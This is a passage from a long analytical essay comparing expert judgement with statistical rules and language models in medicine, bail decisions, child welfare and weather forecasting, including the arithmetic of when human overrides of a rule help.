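The judge may also know something that a weighted sum can't express, such as that two symptoms are dangerous only together, in which case C is above zero. In this example, the judge matches the model when C is about 0.23 and outperforms it when C is higher. A model therefore improves on its judge when the part of the judgments it leaves out is mostly noise.

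Kaufmann and Wittmann collected 35 studies covering 52 tasks. They count 42 tasks in which the model was more accurate, but their list of individual results shows 35, with six ties and 11 tasks in which the judge did better. The average gain in correlation was 0.07. It was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, and the margin of error for experts includes zero. Replacing some weather forecasters with a model did not improve accuracy, nor did replacing Einhorn's pathologists. The pathologists' overall ratings hardly predicted survival, so applying the same weights more consistently could not help.

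Consistency alone therefore improves experienced people's judgments only modestly. Larger gains require recorded outcomes, which can be used to correct the weights given to the evidence as well as keep them consistent.

### What the reviews counted

The largest review of the subject, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) by Grove, Zald and colleagues, covers 136 studies of predictions about health or human behaviour, from medical diagnoses to job success. Mechanical rules were clearly more accurate in 63 studies, clinicians in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 65. Grove and Meehl's earlier report on the same project gave these counts as 64, eight and 64.

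A clear difference meant roughly nine or ten percentage points, such as 60% correct against 50%. Recht describes the threshold as about five points, which understates the usual margin. Five points would be right where both methods are about 90% accurate, because Grove's scale gives more weight to differences near 100%.

Grove and Meehl found no kind of prediction in which clinicians had the advantage. The eight exceptions came from different fields and professions, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the additional information that clinicians often had. Years of training and experience made almost no difference. The kind of formula mattered somewhat more. Fitted weights did best, and plain sums of raw scores did less well. This does not contradict Dawes's results with equal weights, because he put his inputs on a common scale before adding them. Formulas in which one input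 changes the effect of another did better on average, but most of their advantage came from Goldberg's study. Without it, they gained about two percentage points.

Later reviews mostly agree. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) compared mental health practitioners' predictions with statistical ones. In the 48 comparisons from the most rigorous studies they reviewed, statistical methods were 13% more accurate on average. By Recht's count, 52% of those comparisons favoured the statistical method, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the clinician.

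*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, reviewed hiring and university admissions. Predictions were less accurate when people combined the information in their heads than when a formula did it, even if those people knew the job and the organisation well. According to the abstract, as reprinted by Decision Science News, formulas improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50%. That figure refers to the correlation between predictions and later performance, so it does not mean half as many bad hires.

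The most recent review, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), covers the same subject as Burgess. It combined 31 studies that directly compared the tools with unstructured judgement, and included 45,673 judgements of whether someone would offend. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better, even after the researchers allowed for weaknesses in the studies.

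In about half of Grove's studies, however, neither the expert nor the formula was clearly more accurate. Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should count in the formula's favor because it usually costs less. That argument makes more sense for a university with thousands of applications than for an emergency department, where a doctor has to examine the patient anyway.

### Doctors at the bedside

The best evidence on the other side also comes from emergency medicine. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found 31 studies in which doctors and a statistical rule diagnosed the same patients. The studies made 46 comparisons across 13 conditions, including blood clots, broken ankles and appendicitis.

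Sanders and colleagues measured both how many patients each method declared free of the disease and how many of those patients actually had it. In 36 of the 46 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed similar proportions. In nine of those 36, the rule also cleared more patients, which is an improvement. The rule missed more disease in eight comparisons and less in two, but in those two it sent more healthy people for tests.

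Two large studies compared doctors with rules for detecting clots in the lung. In one, with 7,940 patients, doctors detected 69% of the clots and correctly cleared 70% of the patients without one. A rule called the Wells score detected 68% and correctly cleared 72%. In the other, with 8,138 patients, doctors again detected about 70% of the clots, while a rule called PERC detected 96% but correctly cleared only 25% of the patients without one. PERC is far more cautious than the doctors were, which is useful if missing a clot is bad enough, but its higher detection rate doesn't show that it combines the evidence better.

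In 33 of the review's comparisons, the doctors first recorded their findings in a structured way, sometimes including the rule's own items. This may have made them more consistent, so the review does not purely test unaided judgement. Most of the studies also had design problems, but one of the most common would favour the rule, because researchers may have known the diagnosis when they calculated its score.

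Whether an expert or a formula does better probably also depends on the task. A doctor who suspects a clot is judging whether it is already there, can examine the patient, and often learns from a scan the same day whether the suspicion was right. A parole board predicts what a man will do over several years, and it learns little about the men it keeps in prison. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, the doctor has a much better chance to learn. So even if rules beat parole boards, a hospital can't assume that a validated rule will beat its doctors. It needs to compare the two on its own kind of decision, and it has to decide how many missed cases it will accept before it can tell which does better.

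### Why averages favour formulas

Recht argues that Meehl's result should not surprise anyone. He gives a short proof that a statistical rule is almost bound to win once people agree to score predictions by their average accuracy.

Suppose there are N cases. Case i comes with data x_i, and its outcome y_i is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone predicts p_i, and S(p, y) is the penalty for predicting p when the outcome is y. The average penalty is

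(1/N) × the sum of S(p_i, y_i) over all cases

A forecaster who has only the data must treat cases with identical data identically. The cases can therefore go into groups, one for each possible set of data x. If a group has n_x cases, and the event happens in a share q_x of them, the average penalty becomes

the sum over all groups of (n_x/N) × [q_x S(p_x, 1) + (1 − q_x) S(p_x, 0)]

The prediction for each group appears in only one bracket, so the forecaster can choose the best value for each group separately. That value depends only on the penalty and on q_x, the rate at which the event happened among cases with the same data.

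Under squared error, a common penalty equal to (p − y)², the prediction with the lowest average penalty is q_x. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 20 of them will have a heart attack, so q_x is 0.2. Predicting 20% for everyone gives an average penalty of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. A doctor who has a hunch about each patient might instead predict 10% for half of them and 30% for the rest. If the hunches carry no information, so that 20% of each half have a heart attack, varying the predictions raises the average penalty to 0.17.

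Recht calls this *metrical determinism*, meaning that the choice of measure already determines the best procedure. He describes the contest as rigged.

### What the proof leaves out

In the same example, the doctor could beat the formula if the hunches came from something real that the record omits, such as how grey the patient looks. Suppose the two halves turn out to have rates of 10% and 30%. The doctor's average penalty is then 0.15, compared with 0.16 for the formula. The proof excludes this case because it assumes that the doctor and the formula have the same data. Meehl accepted that a clinician might notice a decisive fact outside the data, as in a broken-leg case, but insisted on counting how often such exceptions turned out to be right.

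The proof also assumes the rates are known, and they almost never are. Burgess's 21 facts, treated as yes or no, allow more than two million combinations, and he had data on only 3,000 men. Most combinations never occurred among them, so he could not look up a rate for each. He had to assume that every fact counted equally and that only the total mattered. Any practical formula relies on some shortcut like this, and the evidence that the shortcut beats an expert's judgement comes from the studies, not the proof.

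The proof also doesn't require the rule to come from data. It shows that the best prediction is a fixed function of the recorded facts, and an experienced doctor could write down such a function as well as a statistician could. The proof counts against anyone giving different answers to identical cases.

Even accurate rates can mislead. Burgess's rates described only men the board had released, so they could not show how the men it kept in prison would have behaved. Rates also change over time. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems to keep them accurate, while a medical risk score may stay the same for decades even though it becomes ineffective within years.

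Finally, an average counts only what someone has put into the penalty. A hospital can set the penalty for a missed heart attack at 49 times the penalty for a needless admission, and the proof still works. But Recht points out that a doctor or a judge may consider benefits to the individual that nobody has measured. He also worries that people who follow rules all day will lose their skill, leaving hospitals with worse doctors for the cases the rules don't cover. Both are good reasons to be careful about which decisions to automate, but they don't show that a doctor predicts heart attacks more accurately than a formula.

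### Whether a language model counts as a formula

Grove and Meehl call a prediction mechanical if its procedure is explicit enough to reproduce exactly, so seventy years of studies comparing experts with formulas do not count in a language model's favour merely because it runs on a computer. The mechanical methods in those studies included equations fitted to data, simple tallies of factors that experts had chosen, scales that experts had weighted by hand, and computer programs, including some built to imitate experts. In some of the studies, the winning method applied the experts' own knowledge by machine. The studies therefore support applying knowledge consistently. They are not evidence against using structure supplied by experts, and they provide little evidence about whether a system should learn its knowledge from data or get it from people.

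General models do not clearly have that consistency. One may well give the same answer when it receives exactly the same text. *AI-Automated Risk Operative Stratification for Severe Aortic Stenosis*, a 2025 study of patients with a narrowed heart valve, found no significant variation when researchers put the same query to a language model 40 times. But Meehl's comparison depends on treating the same facts alike, and two doctors can write the same facts in a different order or in different words. These differences may change a language model's recommendation, whereas the HEART total stays the same as long as the five item scores do.

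*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) examines a simple case of this, in which a language model choosing between two answers sometimes reverses its verdict when their order is swapped. In all four models tested, the researchers could predict these reversals from the model's internal activity before it gave a verdict. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's equation, a model that changes its answer because of the order has an R_s below 1 and loses accuracy, just as an inconsistent person does.

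This noise is at least easier to measure in a model than in a doctor. A hospital could submit the same case in 20 wordings and compare the answers, then average them to remove much of the noise. It could also fit a simple formula to the model's predictions, as researchers have done with human judges. Unlike the language model, the formula would have visible weights, as Burgess's count did.

### Language models against scores and regressions

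Several recent studies have compared language models with statistical rules on the same patients. Most tested general models without training them on local outcomes, and the statistical rules usually performed better.

*REACT-LLM* (2025) compared 15 language models with standard statistical methods on seven clinical predictions, using three measures of accuracy. The statistical methods included logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. A language model beat the best statistical method only once, when Gemini 2 Flash scored 0.854 against 0.847 on one measure in an intensive-care task. Larger language models generally did better than smaller ones, but every language model tested is now well behind the best available.

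*Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) tried to identify patients at risk of diabetes from their records. A small network designed for the task outperformed GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, both far larger general models. Training on outcomes also made a large difference. A tiny version of Llama, Meta's general model, at first put almost every patient in the no-risk group. After training on past cases, it had the second-highest AUROC of all the models on one of the two sets of records, though its score of 0.64 was still not very good.

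*LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data* (2026) reports that logistic regression correctly classified 84.1% of patients for heart disease, but concludes that language models are preferable in real clinics. Its evidence cannot support that conclusion because the researchers tested GPT and Gemini on only 30 patients. In a sample that small, a model that is right 84% of the time could easily score anywhere between about 70% and 97%.

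On other tasks, language models have come closer. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026) found that off-the-shelf models could give usable estimates of how long cancer patients would live, but did noticeably worse at ranking patients by risk than on other measures. It also cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 ranked people by their ten-year risk of heart disease about as well as established scores did. Another group found that GPT-4's risk figures for the same task did not match how often the disease occurred. A hospital that discharges patients whose risk is below 2% could not safely use a model with that fault, however well it ranked patients.

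*Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues, 2026) used written case descriptions instead of patients' outcomes. Such a test can show whether a model sorts patients into the European guidelines' categories as doctors do, but not whether the patients in the high-risk category went on to have more heart attacks.

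The clearest success for a language model is the chest-pain model that Wang and colleagues describe, which ranked patients better than a panel of cardiologists did. Like a statistical rule, it had learned from the recorded diagnoses of the same kind of patients. The general models that performed worse than regressions had no such training. These results therefore favour fitting a system to local outcomes, and that system can be a language model.

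These studies offer less support for hand-built scores. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a 2026 study of deaths in intensive care, compared learned models with two long-established scores. None of the learned models was a language model. SOFA, which doctors devised to describe organ failure, had an AUROC of 0.73, and SAPS-II had 0.79. The learned models reached about 0.90, although they used only the first six hours of data while the scores used 24. A hospital that forced its model to follow SOFA's ranking of patients would lose a good deal of accuracy. Forcing a general model to follow a well-tested regression would more often have improved its predictions, at least with the models in these studies.

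Most of these comparisons also used facts already arranged in columns, which suits regressions. Much of a hospital's information about a patient is in letters and notes, which a regression can't use until someone turns them into numbers. A language model can do that, and a statistical rule can then combine the results, much as Einhorn combined his pathologists' ratings. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, a 2026 study of US veterans, tested a version of this. Language models converted clinical notes into numbers, and a separate statistical model learned from past cases how to combine them.

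This usually predicted suicide risk slightly better than counting the words in the notes, but the AUROC for veterans in the low-risk group was only about 0.64. The numbers in that study had no meaning a doctor could check, whereas Einhorn's pathologists rated features they could name. If a language model rated named features, such as how suspicious a patient's history sounds, doctors could compare its ratings with their own, and the hospital could see exactly how much each rating counted.

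## Can anyone tell when a case is an exception?

People who defend expert judgement against formulas often argue that an expert can notice when a case doesn't fit the rule. Meehl himself gave the best-known example. In Recht's retelling, an actuarial table gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema this Friday, because he has gone on 90% of Fridays. But this week he has a broken leg. The table has no entry for broken legs, so its prediction stays at 90%, while anyone who knows about the leg would put the chance near zero.

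A broken leg is an unusually clear exception because nobody disputes the fact and everyone understands why it would keep a man at home. A doctor's sense that a patient looks wrong is much less certain, although the doctor may feel just as sure. Meehl's answer was that "always the actuary will have the final word". If a clinician claims that a case is different, someone should record the claim and later check whether it was right. If such claims turn out to be less accurate than the table, the hospital should ignore them, however confident the clinician is.

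Counting works only if people record their overrides and the reasons for them, and in the Dutch trial of the HEART score, doctors gave no reason for more than half of their overrides. If the same exception keeps recurring and the doctors are consistently right about it, the hospital can write it into the rule. For example, Marfan syndrome could become an automatic reason to keep a chest-pain patient in hospital. The remaining exceptions are too rare or too varied to list, so a hospital can't check them one kind at a time. It has to measure how good a particular doctor or model is at finding exceptions in general.

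### When overriding pays

Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in 2% of cases. A doctor reviews every recommendation and overrides 80% of the wrong ones, but also 5% of the right ones. In 1,000 cases, that gives:

| | Rule wrong | Rule right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor overrides | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Doctor accepts | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 overrides are correct, or about 25%. The rule alone would have made 20 errors. With the doctor's overrides there are 53, made up of the four exceptions the doctor missed and the 49 needless overrides. The doctor is good at spotting exceptions, but they are so rare that even a 5% rate of false alarms causes more errors than the doctor prevents.

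This count treats all errors as equally bad. By the same reasoning as for the discharge threshold, if missing an exception costs k times as much as a needless override, overriding pays when the share p of overrides that are correct meets the condition

p > 1/(1 + k)

If the two errors are equally harmful, more than half of the overrides must be correct for overriding to reduce total harm. If a missed exception is ten times as harmful as a needless override, the break-even share falls to 1/11, or about 9%, which the doctor's 25% easily exceeds. In that case, if a needless override counts as one unit of harm, using the rule alone results in 200 units and letting the doctor override it results in 89.

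The same condition can be written in terms of the doctor's skill. If the rule is wrong in a share e of cases, and the doctor overrides a share h of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones, overriding pays when

h/f > (1 − e)/(e × k)

Here h/f is 16. It would have to exceed 49 if the two errors were equally harmful, but only 4.9 if a missed exception were ten times as harmful as the other error.

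When a rule improves, a doctor's overrides can go from helpful to harmful. If the rule were wrong in only 0.2% of cases, the same doctor would make 1.6 correct overrides and about 50 needless ones in every 1,000 cases. Only 3% of the overrides would be correct, so they would do more harm than good if a missed exception were ten times as harmful as a needless override. A missed exception would have to be more than 31 times as harmful for overriding to help.

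The direction of the override matters even more. Overriding the rule to keep a patient in hospital risks wasting a bed, while overriding it to send a patient home risks a death. If the second error is ten times as bad as the first, overrides to keep patients must be right at least 9% of the time to be worthwhile, and overrides to send them home at least 91% of the time.

When doctors admitted chest-pain patients despite a low HEART score, 1.9% of those patients had a major cardiac event. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a needless admission, admitting a patient does more good than harm only when the risk is above 2%, so the benefits and harms of these overrides roughly balanced. But most of the events were procedures on the arteries, which a hospital stay may itself prompt. Without those procedures, the rate falls to about 0.5%, and the average override would have done more harm than good.

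### People who could see the formula's answer

To override a rule, a person must know its answer and depart from it, but most studies comparing experts with formulas did not show the experts the formula's answer. Dawes and colleagues' 1989 article describes one that did, in which Leli and Filskov had clinicians diagnose progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. A statistical rule classified 83% of new cases correctly, compared with 63% for inexperienced clinicians and 58% for experienced ones. When the clinicians could also see the rule's result, the inexperienced group rose to 68% and the experienced group to 75%, still below the 83% that either group would have scored by copying the rule.

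The rule was wrong in 17% of cases, so the clinicians had plenty of errors to correct. But they worked from the same test results the rule used, so they had no additional information to show them which cases were exceptions.

In a study by Melton, 14 counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 students, using extra information from interviewing each student for about an hour, according to the extracts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Eleven were less accurate than an equation with two inputs, and the other three beat it by margins that chance could explain. Counsellors who knew the equation's prediction still tended to do worse than it did, though the evidence for that was borderline. The equation helped the weakest counsellors most, and they predicted as well as the best ones once they could consult it.

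### Sixty-two bail judges

The largest test of overrides comes from American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The law there lets judges consider only whether a defendant is likely to miss a court date or be arrested again, which the paper calls misconduct. Scoring the judges on prediction alone is therefore fairer than usual.

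The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and earlier arrests, and it recommends detention for about 16% of defendants. The judge also gets a report with details the algorithm does not use, such as whether the defendant is homeless or a court officer has noted signs of mental illness. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even with excellent judgement. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, the benchmark was the misconduct that would have followed from releasing the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

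By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15% of the actual rate. The other 10% of judges did better. An estimated 69% of all the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though that figure has a wide margin of error.

### The defendants nobody released

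The benchmark depends on outcomes that nobody observed. The judge detained some of the 85% of defendants with the lowest scores, so we can't see whether they would have missed a court date if released. If the researchers had assumed that all the detained defendants would have behaved well, or that all would have behaved badly, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

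They dealt with this by using the court's rota. Judges hear cases by shift, so defendants arrested at about the same time are assigned to judges more or less by chance, and each judge gets a similar mix. Some judges release nearly everyone, including the kinds of defendants stricter judges would detain, so their cases show how those defendants behave when free.

Suppose three judges release 80%, 90% and 95% of similar defendants, and 13%, 14% and 14.5% of those they release commit misconduct. A straight line through these points reaches 15% at a release rate of 100%, which estimates the misconduct rate if everyone were released. The researchers repeated this for each cut-off on the algorithm's scale, using only the defendants who scored at or below it. Each result estimates the misconduct rate if the algorithm had released that whole group and nobody else.

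For all defendants together, the line reached 14.7%. The actual misconduct rate among the defendants judges released was 15.9%, so these figures suggest the rate would have been lower if judges had detained nobody. The 14.7% could be off by about two points in either direction, so a more cautious conclusion is that the judges' choice of whom to detain was at best only slightly better than chance.

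The main finding does not depend heavily on the straight line. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, and made the assumption about the remaining defendants that most favoured the judges, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

### What the better judges did differently

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and treated the facts it uses in nearly the same way. Years of experience made no clear difference. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

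Angelova and colleagues modeled each group of judges to find out where the two differed, much as earlier researchers had modeled individual experts. The models predicted the judges' decisions from the algorithm's inputs. The better judges outperformed the model of their group, so whatever they added to those inputs was useful. The worse judges did worse than their model, and what they added was mostly noise.

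Some of that noise is visible in the records. The worse judges were especially likely to detain people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, though neither predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing than the better judges to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. After someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, release rates for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, and the worse judges reacted most strongly. In a survey, the worse judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

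The better judges may have done well partly for reasons other than spotting exceptions. They were also more likely to order supervision, or treatment for drug and alcohol problems, as a condition of release. If those conditions prevent misconduct, part of the judges' advantage came from changing what defendants did, which the algorithm could not do.

It would be hard to give discretion only to the good judges. A judge's results in the first half of the study predicted results in the second half, so the differences were not just luck. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to identify most individuals reliably. Few hospital doctors override a particular score often enough to build a comparable record.

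### A trial that favoured the judge

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict the bail study. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in which a judge either released someone on a signature or required cash bail. In a random half of the cases, the judge also saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, a score calculated from age and criminal history.

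The trial has the same problem of missing outcomes, because nobody knows how a person who had to post cash bail would have behaved after release on a signature. Randomisation solves part of this problem. Suppose each half of the trial contains 100 people, and the same unknown number in each would behave well. If the judge releases 60 of the well-behaved people on a signature without the score and 63 with it, the score has prevented three needless demands for cash, whatever the unknown number is.

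The score made no clear difference to the judge's accuracy. The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but made about as many mistakes as before.

The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the score had replaced the judge. No case in the trial was decided that way, so they could calculate only a range of possible results. The score was still clearly worse than the judge in one respect, because it would have demanded cash from more people who would have behaved well anyway. A language model also classified cases less accurately than the judge did. The study dates from 2024, so that result is weak evidence about current models.

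How much this matters depends on how bad each error is. For new violent crime, the judge was clearly better than the score if a needless demand for cash was at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed crime. For missed court dates, the ratio had to be at least 1.63. Below those ratios, the data did not show which was better, and the score was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

### Staff who caught a faulty score

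The most encouraging evidence for human overrides comes from a software fault. Since 2016, call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. The county later discovered that the system was miscalculating some inputs, mostly because database queries returned zeros instead of the real counts. Some families therefore got the wrong score, although the error was often small.

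In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown to workers. Workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, and they tended to investigate cases whose risk the faulty score had underestimated. However, they relied slightly too much on the tool when a high score meant they needed a supervisor's approval to close a case.

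Nobody had told the workers about the fault, but they had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, so they still had this information when an input to the score was wrongly zero. The study is good evidence that staff can notice when a score has gone wrong. It doesn't show that they can improve on a score that is working properly, because it measures success by agreement with the corrected score and not by what later happened to the children.

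### Why the results differ

The bail study and the Wisconsin trial conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different things. The bail study had the algorithm release exactly as many people as each judge did, so only its ranking of defendants mattered. The trial used the score's recommendations as they stood, and these were stricter than the judge's decisions. In cases where the judge had not seen the score, the score recommended cash bail 36.5% of the time, while the judge imposed it 25.2% of the time. New violent crime followed only about 5% of cases. If the only aim is to prevent violent crime, demanding cash bail in over a third of cases will be unnecessary in most of them, however well the score ranks people. The score might have done much better with a higher cut-off.

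The algorithm in the bail study also had a better chance of fitting local conditions, because the city had developed it on its own defendants and updated it several times. Many jurisdictions share the Public Safety Assessment, and they do not all calculate it the same way. The trial was also much smaller and took place in one county, where the judge may have been as good as the best tenth of judges in the bail study.

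Access to independent information helps explain the child-welfare result, because the call workers had spoken to the person reporting the problem. The city's judges had extra facts, but little opportunity to find out which ones mattered. They usually made up their minds from the written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything during it.

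People may also override a recommendation for reasons unrelated to spotting exceptions. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. This fits the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. If a released person commits a crime, a judge who went against the algorithm's advice may be held responsible, while a judge who followed the advice can cite it as a defense.

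Other overrides never appear in the records. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services in the United States, many of them officers who prepare risk scores for the court. In Virginia, officers can formally override a recommendation by giving written reasons. Some also change the result earlier, by how they fill in the score. One item, for example, is whether the defendant works at least 20 hours a week, and officers can disagree about whether informal work counts. Meehl's method of counting can't detect these overrides, because on paper the officer followed the rule. A doctor can override a HEART score in the same way, by describing the patient's history as more or less suspicious.

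*Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This is not surprising, given how many things influence the way people use a score.

Results from medicine are mixed too. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from the guidelines. Another study found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. That may reflect expertise, since doctors have good reason to choose well for their own families, but it may also reflect overconfidence.

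### When the model can read the notes

In 1954 only a person could supply the fact about the broken leg. Recht points out that language models can now process detailed health records, so the general model may be more likely to find an exception than a doctor with ten minutes per patient. It can read every old letter in the file, including the one that mentions Marfan syndrome. The question of whether overriding improves decisions then applies to the model as well.

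A model that reads everything will find something unusual about almost everybody, so it can catch nearly every exception and still do more harm than following the rule. Suppose 20 of 1,000 cases are exceptions, and the model catches 95% of them, compared with the doctor's 80%, but also flags 20% of the cases in which the rule is right. It makes 19 correct overrides and 196 needless ones. If a needless override does one unit of harm and a missed exception does ten, the model's total is 206 units, compared with 200 from always following the rule.

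Requiring the doctor and the model to agree before overriding the rule would greatly reduce harm. If they make their mistakes independently, both will flag 76% of the rule's errors but only 1% of its correct answers. That gives about 15 correct overrides and 10 needless ones, and total harm falls to 58 units. With about 15 errors in all, the arrangement would beat the rule even if both kinds of error were equally harmful. But the doctor has to judge the case before seeing the model's flag, or the doctor may simply go along with it. The gain also shrinks if both trust the same mistaken note.

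In the study of suicide risk among US veterans, using language models to read the notes usually predicted risk only slightly better than counting words. But we can't learn much about exceptions from overall accuracy. If one file in 5,000 contains a decisive fact, handling every such case correctly raises overall accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. To test whether a model can recognise exceptions, researchers would have to look separately at the cases where it departs from the score, as Meehl wanted them to do with clinicians.

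The bail study suggests that some of the information good overriders use may be hard to get from documents. Angelova and colleagues turned many of the extra details in the written reports into data, such as homelessness and the officers' warnings, and added them to their model of the better judges. These judges had reduced misconduct by 1.5 points compared with the algorithm, but the added details explained almost none of that improvement. A language model might pick up combinations or shades of meaning that this coding loses, but not anything the judges learned outside the report. Its decisions would also lack the benefit of a well-chosen treatment programme unless someone let it recommend one.

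Early results on doctors overriding general models resemble Leli and Filskov's. In the NOHARM study, doctors working with GPT-5.4 scored lower than the leading models did alone, partly because they left out some of its good advice. The study used written requests for advice, so the doctors couldn't examine patients or ask questions. At the bedside, a doctor may see that a patient is grey and sweating before anyone has written it down. Doctors therefore have the strongest case for overruling a model when they know facts it hasn't received, and a much weaker one when they are only weighing the same documents differently.

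A hospital that uses HEART should also consider how harmful each kind of error is when deciding how much freedom to give the model. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a needless admission, the model needs to be right only 2% of the time to justify keeping a low-scoring patient in hospital, but 98% of the time to justify sending a high-scoring patient home. The hospital could reasonably let the model keep low-scoring patients long before it let the model send high-scoring ones home. It would still have to monitor needless admissions, because beds are limited.

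A model's claims are at least easier to count than a doctor's. The hospital can run the model on thousands of old cases before it affects any patient, and again whenever the developer releases a new version. The old records need careful handling, because notes written after the decision may give away the diagnosis. They also can't show what would have happened to admitted patients if they had been sent home. To find out whether the model's flags improve decisions, the hospital could copy the Wisconsin trial and show doctors the flags in a random half of cases.

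## Does built-in knowledge help in conditions the data do not cover?

Testing a model on thousands of past cases shows how it handles similar conditions, but not how it will handle conditions that have never occurred. Supporters of built-in knowledge expect it to help most in those new conditions, because a law of physics holds whether or not anyone has recorded a similar case. Weather forecasting tests this most cleanly because physics-based and learned models forecast the same events, the outcome is known within days, and a forecast doesn't change the weather. By contrast, a judge who detains a defendant changes what that defendant can do.

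### Two ways to forecast the weather

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses equations to calculate how air, heat and moisture move through it. It starts from an estimate of the present weather, calculates the weather a short time later, and repeats this step until it reaches the forecast date. Experts also have to supply approximations for processes too small for the grid, such as individual clouds. The leading example is HRES, the high-resolution model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The centre also runs an *ensemble*, which makes 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points to show the range of possible outcomes.

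Learned models contain no such equations. Developers give a neural network many examples of past weather and adjust it until it can predict the state of the atmosphere several hours later. To forecast further ahead, the network uses its own prediction as the next input. This takes much less computing power than solving the equations (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*).

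Even so, learned weather models depend on physics. Most are trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Most also start each forecast from a physics-based system's estimate of the current weather. The comparison is therefore between models that use physics to make the forecast and models that use it only to prepare the data.

### The test on broken records

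In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) report the first global test of learned models on record-breaking weather. For each calendar month in each of 244,450 land grid cells, they found the most extreme value from 1979 to 2017, a period all the learned models had trained on. A reading from 2018 or 2020 counted as a record if it was more extreme than that value. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. There were far fewer separate events, because one heatwave can set records in many neighbouring cells.

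Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with three learned models, GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. Across all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three predicted wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft limit near the most extreme value in the training data.

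In KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), Sebastian Engelke, one of the researchers, gives the usual explanation, that neural networks have trouble predicting values outside the range of their training data, while the laws of physics still apply when the atmosphere enters a state nobody has observed.

Judging forecasts only on record days can reward the wrong model, because one that predicted record heat every day would score well on those days and be useless on all the others. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked errors over the whole year and found them to be of similar size for every model, so HRES was not simply exaggerating. They also counted false alarms, and for any given share of warnings that proved correct, HRES caught more records than GraphCast did. Finally, they looked only at cases in which HRES and an operational version of GraphCast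 had both predicted a record, whether or not a record occurred. HRES was still more accurate, though this test had far fewer cases.

### Averages and yardsticks

The three learned models were already an older generation when the study appeared, as the weather researcher Leonardo Olivetti told Tandon. Each gives a single forecast, and its training favors predicting the average of the possible outcomes.

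Suppose a city's record is 40 °C, and tomorrow has an 80% chance of a high of 38 °C and a 20% chance of a high of 43 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 39 °C, which is four degrees too low if the high is 43 °C. Evaluating forecasts only on even hotter days makes the shortfall larger. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) concludes that errors that grow with the margin above the record do not prove that a model has a ceiling.

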